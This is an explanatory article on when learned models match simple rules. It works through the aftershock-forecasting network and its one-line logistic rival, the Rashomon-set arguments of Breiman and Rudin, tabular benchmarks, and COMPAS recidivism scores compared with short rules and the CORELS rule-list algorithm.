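# When a Learned Model Matches a Simple Rule, and Whether to Replace It

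## What does it mean for a learned model to rediscover a simple rule?

A learned model is a function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data. Neural networks are the best-known kind, and the largest have billions of parameters. An explicit rule is a formula, scorecard, short decision tree or program that a person can read in full and apply step by step. A model can be both, such as a formula with two fitted coefficients that anyone can apply with a calculator. A black box is a model that nobody can follow in this way, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret, as with some of the commercial scores that American courts use to predict reoffending.

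Researchers have repeatedly found black-box models that predict no better than a rule with a few terms, and occasionally they find that a model uses such a rule internally. In both cases, people say the model has "rediscovered" the rule. The word covers several claims that need different evidence, and a dispute among seismologists shows how easily people confuse them.

### The aftershock network

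A large earthquake, the mainshock, sets off smaller ones around it, called aftershocks. Seismologists have good empirical laws for how big aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but forecasting where they will strike is harder. In August 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used a neural network to forecast these locations in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*. They took 199 reconstructions of how faults had slipped in 118 mainshocks and divided the ground around each rupture into cubes 5 km on a side, out to 100 km and down to 50 km. A cube counted as positive if at least one aftershock struck inside it between one second and one year after the mainshock. For each cube, they calculated how the mainshock had changed the stress in the rock, which takes six numbers to describe. The network received the absolute values of those six numbers and the negatives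 of those absolute values, twelve inputs in all.

Six layers of 50 units each then turned the twelve inputs into a single figure between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of an aftershock in that cube. Of the network's 13,451 parameters, 650 connect the inputs to the first layer, 2,550 connect each of the five pairs of adjacent layers, and 51 produce the output. The team used about three quarters of the mainshocks for training and kept the rest for testing.

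They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a random cube that had an aftershock scores higher than a random cube that had none. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.849. The usual physical measure, the Coulomb failure stress change, which estimates how far the mainshock pushed nearby faults towards slipping, reached 0.583. *Nature* reported the result under the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

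AUC made the predictions look better than they were because it doesn't account for how rare the positives are, and fewer than 2% of cubes in the training data contained an aftershock. Only 6% of the test cubes that the network gave a probability above one half contained one. The corresponding figure for Coulomb stress was 3%.

### The same score from one line of arithmetic

The following spring, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) reproduced the network in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, then replaced it with a logistic regression, the standard statistical formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability. Their first version had one input, the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, and two parameters, a weight and a constant. Its AUC was 0.85. Of the cubes to which it gave a probability above one half, 5.4% had aftershocks, the same share as for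 their copy of the network.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, and a logistic regression with one input and a positive weight ranks them by that input. Sorting the cubes by total stress change therefore gives the same AUC as the two-parameter regression, without fitting anything.

Nobody measures stress underground, however. Seismologists calculate it from assumptions about the rock, and the errors can be large. So Mignan and Broccardo tried two simpler quantities: r, the shortest distance from the cube to the rupture, and d, the average slip on the fault, both in metres. With those the AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. The whole model is

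z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a cube 10 km (10,000 m) from the rupture of an earthquake whose fault slipped by 1 m on average, the logarithms of distance and slip are 4 and 0, so z = 10.18 − 9.28 + 0 = 0.90. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.90)) = 1 / (1 + 0.407), or about 0.71. At 50 km, z drops to −0.72 and the probability to 0.33.

The 0.71 for a cube 10 km from the fault overstates the chance of an aftershock there, because Mignan and Broccardo, like the original team, removed negative cubes until half the training data were positive. In the full data, only 85,850 of about 4.7 million cubes are positive. A probability of 0.71 means odds of 2.46 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the true ratio of positive to negative cubes, about 0.0184, gives odds of 0.045, or a chance of roughly 4% that the cube has an aftershock within the year, which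 is a bit more than twice the average cube's chance.

The coefficients are also easy to interpret. In a survey later the same year, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) rewrote the formula as a power law. When the fitted coefficients are converted from base-10 logarithms, the odds of an aftershock are almost exactly proportional to the square root of the slip, divided by the distance. Doubling the distance therefore halves the odds, and quadrupling the slip doubles them. Seismologists would have recognised the dependence on distance, because they had long accepted, as Mignan (2019) points out in *Forecasting aftershocks*, that aftershocks thin out with distance from the rupture roughly as a power law.

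### What the original team answered

In October 2019, *Nature* published the criticism as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply from Brendan Meade, the network paper's senior author. Meade did not contest the numbers, and called the finding that a simpler model can closely approximate the network "a core result of our paper and one that we described in detail" (quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, 2019).

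Meade was right on the facts. The 2018 paper reports AUCs of about 0.847 for two single stress measures, the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion (which engineers use to judge when a material will give way), and 0.849 for the network. When the team left out the deepest cubes, each single measure scored 0.838 and the network scored 0.833. The network scored higher in eighteen of twenty further runs on smaller samples, though DeVries and colleagues called the values comparable. They presented these results as a success for the network because it had led them to physical quantities that forecast aftershocks much better than Coulomb stress does.

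The chronology is a problem for that account. According to Mignan and Broccardo, the same group had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from these stress measures in 2017, without a deep network. The network was therefore hardly needed to make the finding, though it may well have confirmed it.

The data scientist Rajiv Shah raised a separate complaint in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). The network scored much higher on the test data than on the training data, the opposite of what one expects, and he took this as a sign of leakage, meaning that information about the test cases had slipped into training. *Nature* declined to issue a correction, saying that the study was meant to give insight into the natural world, not into the details of algorithm design. Leakage would matter a good deal for judging how well anyone can forecast aftershocks, but less for comparing the network with the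 simple rule, since leaked information usually helps the more flexible model, and the network only matched the rule's performance.

The network's 13,451 parameters added so little partly because of the inputs it received. Each cube was a separate case with its own twelve numbers, so the network could not use patterns that stretch across the map, as it could in image recognition. Mignan and Broccardo add that taking absolute values removes the signs of the stress changes, which produce the distinctive lobes of a stress map. To a first approximation, this leaves only distance from the rupture, scaled by the size of the slip. They also trained much smaller networks on the same inputs, including one with a single layer of 30 units, and again got 0.85.

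Mignan speculates that Coulomb stress would also score about 0.85 if one assumed that the mainshock released all the regional stress. If this is correct, the network's original lead came largely from an unlucky choice of baseline.

In *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2021) went beyond the yes-or-no test and measured how well each method estimates the number of aftershocks. Simple stress measures, which are also explicit rules, beat both classic Coulomb stress and the distance-and-slip formula.

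### Neural earthquake forecasts in 2026

Forecasting where aftershocks fall is one task among several, and the more common one is to forecast when earthquakes will come and how many. The simple competitor there is ETAS, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, which seismologists have used for decades. It treats every earthquake as a possible parent of others:

rate at time t = μ + Σ K e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) (t − tᵢ + c)^(−p)

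The constant μ is the background rate. The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, each with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. Larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, and the rate of triggering falls with time. With the settings that Mignan and Broccardo chose for simulations in their survey, a magnitude 6 earthquake directly triggers about 36 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more per day after one day, and about 3 per day after ten days. The sum is tedious to compute for a long catalogue, but every term in it can be inspected.

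For a long time it was hard to know whether neural networks beat this, because few people checked. Of the 77 articles on neural earthquake prediction in Mignan and Broccardo's survey, only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and most of those used another machine-learning method as the baseline. Some test sets were also tiny. One much-cited network got a perfect score for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test set contained only two of them.

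Better tests have since been published. Stockman (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, built a public benchmark from standard catalogues and used it to test five neural point processes, which are networks that forecast the times and places of events from earlier ones. None of the five outperformed ETAS.

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) shows how a network's lead can disappear. The task was to forecast weekly counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in 17 map cells over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. The network looked clearly better than a linear model with the same seven inputs, which included recent counts and the time since the last sizeable earthquake. Its deviance, a measure of how far forecast counts are from observed ones, was 6.6% lower, and it did better in all five test years.

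But the comparison favored the network, which also received the identity of each cell, encoded as eight fitted numbers, while the linear model had one constant for the whole region. Some cells are more active than others. When Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's lead shrank to 3.4%, and it won in two years out of five. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.57).

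Even the 3.4% came from one cell in one week, out of 4,420 cell-weeks. That cell had recorded nothing above magnitude 4.5 for ten years, so its intercept drove the linear forecast practically to zero, and then two earthquakes struck in April 2020. Without that entry, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model and within about 0.1% of ETAS. The network therefore had no detectable advantage, though the catalogue is too small to rule out a real difference of a few per cent in either direction. Alim's paper corrects an earlier version of the same work. Five of the six effects in the earlier version's main table changed sign once Alim trained the network from several random starting points instead of one.

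Neural networks have done better when they build on the simple rule. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, fed quantities from ETAS into a neural network along with the recent history of earthquakes. On the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy, with small earthquakes kept in the input, the hybrid forecast the timing of events better than either ETAS or a purely neural model. It also had the best timing scores on all five of Stockman's benchmark catalogues when the input included the smallest earthquakes available. It did not consistently forecast magnitudes better than the Gutenberg–Richter law, a 1944 formula for how rapidly earthquakes become rarer with size. As of 2026, purely neural forecasts do not reliably beat ETAS, and the clearest improvement on it has come from a model that incorporates ETAS.

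### Accuracy match, fidelity and mechanism match

All the comparisons so far concern how well a model predicts earthquakes. An explicit rule and a learned model have an accuracy match when they predict the outcome equally well. The usual mistake is to conclude from such a match that the network "is really just" the rule. An accuracy match does not even show that the two give the same answers.

Suppose two classifiers each answer yes or no on 100 cases, and each gets 66 right and 34 wrong, roughly the accuracy of the commercial scores for reoffending. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They never disagree if they make the same 34 mistakes, and they disagree on 68 cases if none of their mistakes overlap. Two classifiers with 66% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of cases. If their mistakes are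 statistically independent, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or about 45%.

Swapping one of these classifiers for the other could reverse a court's or a bank's decision for two people in three without changing the overall error rate.

The range of possible disagreement narrows as accuracy rises. Two classifiers with equal accuracy a, at or above one half, can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of cases, which is 2% at 99% accuracy. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees similar predictions only when both models are near-perfect, and many of the best-known ties between simple rules and complex models occur on problems where all methods have mediocre accuracy.

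The same arithmetic applies to AUC, since AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs that a score puts in the right order. The aftershock network misorders about 15% of these pairs and the distance-and-slip formula about 14%. Given only those two numbers, the network and the formula could order anywhere from 1% to 29% of the pairs differently. The AUCs give no information about how they order two positive cubes or two negative ones.

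Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, a rule reproduces a model's outputs when the two are compared case by case. It limits how much they can differ in accuracy: a rule that gives the model's answer on 98% of cases can differ from it in accuracy by at most two percentage points. But similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity, so researchers who want fidelity tend to fit the rule to the model's outputs instead of to the real outcomes, a procedure called distillation. Mignan and Broccardo fitted their formulas to the aftershocks themselves, so their procedure did not push the formulas towards the network's particular mistakes.

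A mechanism match is an even stronger finding. It requires showing that the model's internal computation carries out the rule. High fidelity is not enough, because different procedures can give identical answers. For example, one person can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result, and both get 5,050. The distinction may not matter in the cases already checked, but it matters in unchecked cases, where procedures that have agreed so far can give different answers.

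The aftershock work firmly established that the learned model and the simple rule matched in accuracy. The comparison used the same earthquakes, test set and measure for both, and the original team agreed on the numbers.

The evidence on fidelity is suggestive but partial. DeVries and colleagues compared their network's outputs with simple stress measures and found that each of three measures accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the output from place to place. However, they used idealised faults, which are simpler than real ruptures (the main example was a straight rupture with a uniform slip of 1 m), and averaged the maps over the fault's compass direction before comparing them. For real earthquakes, Mignan and Broccardo printed maps side by side for three mainshocks. The contours from the network and the single-stress formula look much alike, while the maps from distance and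 slip are simpler and blurrier. This is some evidence of fidelity, but it rests on comparing three earthquakes by eye rather than measuring the match across the test set.

There is no evidence of a mechanism match, because neither team examined what the hidden layers compute. The network might have arrived at the sum of the absolute stress components, since all six are among its inputs and a single unit could add them. But the maximum shear stress and the von Mises criterion also passed 98%, and these are different formulas, since rotating the coordinate axes changes the sum of absolute values but not the other two. All three fit the network's output on the idealised faults about equally well, but at most one of them can be what the network calculates, and it may be none.

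## Why do simple rules often match complex models, and where do they fall short?

Aftershock forecasting is a noisy problem, meaning that identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two cubes of rock can have the same twelve stress numbers, yet only one has an aftershock. A model given only those numbers must make the same prediction for both. Many of the well-known cases in which simple rules perform as well as complex models come from noisy problems. A mathematical argument explains why noise should make such cases common, but it also depends on a premise about the simple models that noise alone does not guarantee.

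### Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) by the statistician Leo Breiman. He had co-developed CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, and then invented the random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Breiman wanted statisticians to stop assuming that a simple formula had generated their data and to use whatever predicted best. He thought this meant giving up some interpretability. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes his claim that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

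In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that linear models with equal weights, or even random weights of the right sign, predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than expert judges did. Robert Holte reported in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993) that rules using a single feature were usually only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees. David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that the first simple model usually captures most of the available accuracy, and that the small gains from further refinement often vanish in practice because populations change and labels are unreliable.

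Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made this objection to Breiman directly in a comment on the 2001 paper. He wrote that he had tried many ways of making a scorecard more complex, and none improved its results on new cases. The scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it was typical, and she bases her argument on an idea from Breiman's paper.

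### The Rashomon set

Breiman had noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. The model in F with the lowest loss is f*, and θ is a small margin. If loss is measured as the share of wrong cases and θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F whose training accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

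*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argued that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tried to explain why noisy data lead to large Rashomon sets. Rudin's 2025 paper combines the two arguments.

### From noise to simple models

Suppose a medical test gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 100, and everyone above 50 has a certain condition. Chance then flips 30% of the recorded diagnoses. This is a lot of noise but not an absurd amount, since Semenova and colleagues cite estimates of 8% to 38.5% for wrong labels in real datasets. If a model agrees with the true rule on a share a of patients, its expected accuracy against the recorded diagnoses is

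0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

The true rule has a = 1 and scores 70%. No model can do better, however many parameters it has.

The argument begins with the variance of the loss. A correct prediction has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, so a model with error rate L has a loss variance of L(1 − L). Flipping 30% of the labels raises the true rule's loss variance from 0 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance also rises for other models when labels flip at random.

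Higher variance makes it harder for a model to generalize, or do as well on new cases as on the training data. A very flexible model might memorize the training set and give each new patient the diagnosis of the training patient with the closest reading. It matches every training diagnosis. But 30% of the diagnoses it copies are wrong, so on new patients it agrees with the true rule only 70% of the time, and its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%. The one-threshold rule is about 70% accurate on both training and new patients.

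The general proof of this step is weaker than the example. For models in the Rashomon set, it puts an upper limit on how far the error on new cases can exceed the training error, and the main term in that limit is

√( (2σ² / n) × log(|R| / δ) )

where σ² is the largest loss variance in the set, n the number of training cases, |R| the number of models in the set and δ the accepted chance that the limit fails. More variance raises the limit, but a higher limit doesn't prove that the gap itself grows. The authors therefore also added noise to four real datasets, and the gap for decision trees of a fixed depth did grow.

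An analyst who sees this gap will usually switch to a smaller class of models, for instance by limiting tree depth. In the experiments, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, led to shallower trees as the noise increased. It also led to fewer trees in gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

A smaller class of models tends to have a higher Rashomon ratio, because allowing more complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for decision trees under some assumptions about the data. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four terms, and found that it fell as the models became more complex. When many models are good, some of them are likely to be simpler. For example, a complicated polynomial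 can often be closely approximated by one with fewer terms.

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set directly. In the medical example, let the models be all possible thresholds and let θ be one percentage point. If all the diagnoses are correct, a threshold of 51 misclassifies 1% of patients, so the set runs from 49 to 51. If 30% of the diagnoses are flipped, each percentage point of disagreement with the true rule lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the set runs from 47.5 to 52.5.

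Limited test data also make differences hard to detect. On 1,000 test patients, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the true rule is 70% accurate, a model that departs from it on 5% of patients will be 68% accurate. When researchers test the two on separate groups of 1,000, the model will score higher than the rule about one time in six. Testing both on the same patients is much more sensitive, because only the 50 or so patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference then falls to 0.7 points. Even so, a model that departs from the rule on 1% of patients is only 0.4 points less accurate, with a standard error of 0.3, so the two will usually look equally accurate.

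In another experiment, Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and counted the near-optimal trees of depth four. The number of trees rose on average, and on most datasets they also disagreed more with each other. So the noise that makes it common for a simple rule to match a complex model's accuracy also makes that match weaker evidence that the two make the same predictions.

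### When noise is not enough

Suppose the true answer is yes exactly when two yes/no inputs differ. All four combinations are equally common, and chance flips 30% of the labels. A decision tree that splits on one input and then the other can reach the maximum accuracy of 70%. A model that adds up a separate contribution from each input can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy is at most 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 60%. That is ten points below the maximum, even though the labels are no noisier than in the medical example.

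In a 2019 paper, Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that the Rashomon set of a complex class contains simple models, assuming that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. They also assume that the Rashomon set is large and that the loss is smooth, so that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss. Under these conditions, there are at least as many good simple models as there are separate balls of a certain size that fit inside the set, because each ball contains one. Semenova and her coauthors acknowledge that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice.

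A high Rashomon ratio can't replace the approximation premise, because it compares models only with the best one in their own class. For example, if a class contains only the models "always yes" and "always no", and the dataset has equal numbers of yes and no, both models are useless because they are right only half the time. The Rashomon ratio is still 100%, since they are equally accurate.

The 2019 paper also considers the case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are near-optimal, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them. But as the paper notes, nobody chooses a class of simple models at random. Short rules resemble each other, so they may all miss the same pattern.

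The approximation premise seems to hold fairly often. On 52 public datasets, Semenova and colleagues gradually enlarged a class of decision trees or polynomials. Each time, the training error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank, which suggests that a moderately simple class could already fit the data nearly as well as the larger ones. As an easy check, they suggest running several standard methods on the same data. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth looking for a simple model in it.

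The link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly empirical, according to the 2023 paper's discussion of limitations. Most of the paper's results also score each prediction as simply right or wrong, and it is unclear how far they apply to other loss functions.

### Images and language

If a photograph shows a chair, the answer to "is there a chair?" is yes every time the photograph appears. Rudin calls such problems non-noisy and includes computer vision and language processing among them. Without flipped labels, a model that is wrong on 5% more of the cases loses five points of accuracy instead of two. Noise doesn't hold accuracy down in these problems or give the analyst a reason to switch to smaller models, so the argument from noise doesn't apply to them.

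Simple models based on individual pixels are also poor approximations, because moving a chair slightly to the left in an image changes a large share of the pixel values but not the correct answer. Decision trees have the same problem because each question in a tree usually tests a single input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives this as the reason trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

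Language fits Rudin's division less neatly. Deciding whether a review is positive is nearly noise-free, but language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Large networks still predict text far better than any short rule, because no short rule comes close to approximating what they have learned. For language, then, whether a short rule can approximate the model matters more than the amount of noise.

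### What counts as simple

Breiman and Rudin disagree partly about what "simple" means. Breiman was thinking mainly of linear models and trees grown by CART. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so if age is an input, each additional year must change the score by the same amount. This is wrong for reoffending, where the risk falls with age and then levels off.

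Rudin's notion is broader and covers any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. It includes generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each curve f can bend, flatten or jump, and a reader can inspect it on its own graph. But the model cannot represent an outcome that depends on whether two inputs differ unless it includes a term for that pair.

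Rudin's list also includes optimized decision trees. CART builds a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point, and never checks whether a different combination of questions would have made a better tree. Modern algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole, often within minutes. Breiman's B for prediction therefore applies to CART, and trees in general may deserve a higher grade.

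Scorecards are the simplest additive models because they reduce each curve to a few steps, each worth a fixed number of points. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) gives an example for hospital admission with heart failure, fitted to data from the UK Biobank health study. Smoking adds 1.1 points, and being in one's sixties adds 0.9 compared with being under 50. The points are on a logarithmic scale, so a 65-year-old smoker has about 7.4 times the risk (e^(1.1 + 0.9)) of a 45-year-old non-smoker whose other readings are the same.

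### What broad benchmarks show

Rudin's confidence comes partly from experience. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. She now writes that neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems", and that they can't. Her claim is about right for many datasets but too strong in general.

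The most useful evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. The team examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial data and datasets that were too small, among others. They compared 16 methods, including linear models and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from small trees and can include terms for pairs of inputs.

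TabArena's leaderboard ranks methods by how often each beats the others. Based on that ranking, the tuned additive model would be expected to beat the top-ranked neural network on about one dataset in six. But the ranking ignores the size of the differences, and many are tiny. The table gives each model type's best AUC on eight of the yes/no tasks.

| Task | Linear | Additive (EBM) | Best complex model |
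|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at a fitness class | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Onset of diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Trouble repaying consumer debt | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Employee access requests | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |
| Acceptance of a coupon while driving | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
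| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |

In the first four rows, the additive model is within 0.01 of the best complex model. Even this gap is slightly exaggerated, because the last column reports the highest score from more than a dozen methods, and the highest score is partly luck. The linear model does much worse on several tasks, scoring 0.10 below the best complex model on bank customers and 0.12 below it on coupons. Someone who compared only linear models with complex ones would therefore have found plenty of support for Breiman.

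The coupon task is a problem for Rudin's argument. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is surely a noisy outcome, yet the best network leads the additive model by 0.045, many times the uncertainty of about 0.006 that Erickson and colleagues report for each score. This is probably because the inputs work in combination. For example, a coupon for a bar may appeal to someone driving with friends but not to someone driving with a child. A small optimized tree might capture some of these combinations, but TabArena did not include one.

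Complex models tend to beat simple ones by more when the outcome is a physical measurement, as the theory predicts. When models predicted the noise made by an aircraft wing section in a wind tunnel, the typical error was 4.7 decibels for the linear model, 1.9 for the additive model and 1.1 for the best complex model.

A tie between today's methods also doesn't prove they have reached the limit set by noise, since all of them may be missing the same pattern. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on other tables, with CatBoost, a leading form of gradient boosting. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TabPFN-3 would win on 13 or more about once in 1,100 tries. Complex methods can evidently still improve on each other on noisy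 data.

TabArena's additive models are also too complex to count as index-card rules. By default, the benchmark averages eight copies of a model, each fitted to a different part of the training data, and evaluating the curves requires a computer. Georgantas and Richiardi tested scorecards that a person can add up by hand against XGBoost, another form of gradient boosting. XGBoost had lower error on all four tasks with a numerical outcome, by as much as 24% for insurance costs. Its AUC was 0.003 to 0.025 higher on four yes/no tasks, but the scorecard did slightly better on two of four tasks about the timing of disease. The setup favored XGBoost because Georgantas and Richiardi tuned it for each dataset and left the scorecard's settings fixed.

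Among the yes/no tasks, the gap was largest on home-equity credit, where the scorecard reached 0.776 and XGBoost 0.801. TabArena's additive model had practically tied with the best model on that task, and ordinary logistic regression, which is also additive, reached 0.789. Much of the scorecard's gap therefore probably came from cutting each input into a few bands.

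## How close do simple rules come to commercial recidivism scores?

Whether someone reoffends within two years depends on work, friends, policing and luck, and court databases record little of that. Recidivism, or reoffending, is therefore a noisy problem on which simple rules should do well. American courts often predict it with commercial scores whose formulas the vendors keep secret, and several teams have tested how much better those scores are than a rule anyone can read.

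### COMPAS

Most of these tests concern COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998 and added predictions of reoffending in 2000. By 2018, COMPAS had been used to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

An assessment collects up to 137 pieces of information, from past arrests to how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software combines some of them into a raw score, compares it with the scores of a local population and reports a whole number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The software produces one score for any new crime and another for violent crime. Researchers who need a yes-or-no prediction usually count medium and high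 scores as "yes".

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, list Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among the states that used COMPAS. They write that risk scores matter most in decisions about bail, parole and social services, and have played only a minor role in sentencing. But a sentencing case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), tested the secrecy of COMPAS. The defendant argued that a score he could not examine violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim because the score was only advisory, but it required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the vendor treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

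### Age and prior convictions

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel, a student at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid asked what all this information added. They used data from the news organization ProPublica, which had collected the COMPAS scores and later arrests of 7,214 people charged in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

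Dressel and Farid first tested human judgment. They recruited about 400 people online, and each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a sample of 1,000 and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave age, sex, the current charge, and the adult and juvenile record. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. About 20 people judged each defendant, and their majority view was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Since 48% of the sample reoffended, always predicting "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

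Next they fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in the descriptions. It was right 66.6% of the time, while COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time on the full data. They then cut the inputs to age and total number of prior convictions, and described the result as still "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. Such a rule adds points for each conviction, subtracts points for each year of age and predicts reoffending above a fixed total. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the rule's errors also had almost the same racial pattern as those of COMPAS, which wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

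COMPAS and the majority of the lay judges made the same prediction for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants and disagreed on the other 308. Given their accuracies, the majority must have been right on about 163 of those and COMPAS on about 145. A gap of 18 is about what chance would produce, so the two were equally accurate for practical purposes, but switching from one to the other would have changed the prediction for nearly a third of the defendants.

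### An optimal rule list

A team that included Rudin asked for something stronger than a rule that happens to do well. They wanted the best rule of its kind, with a proof that no better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe an algorithm called CORELS that searches for such rules. On the ProPublica data it found this one:

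1. If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has 2–3 prior offenses, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offenses, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first line that fits a person decides the prediction. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λK

where K is the number of rules before the final default and λ is a small penalty for each. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth including.

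Checking every list would take too long, since 100 candidate conditions give about 9 billion ordered lists of five rules. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of the cases, so that R = 0.36, and the search reaches a list whose first two rules misclassify 35% of all cases. Every longer list that starts with those two rules will make the same mistakes, because later rules apply only to people who matched no earlier rule. Including the penalty for two rules, R is at least 0.37 for all these lists, so CORELS discards them without checking them.

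CORELS also rules out lists in other ways. A rule that applies to fewer than 1% of cases can't belong to the best list, because deleting it would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error. When several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS extends only the best of them. Once it has evaluated or ruled out every list, the best one it has found is optimal. For problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of people, it usually finds the best list within seconds and takes about ten minutes to finish proving that no other list is better.

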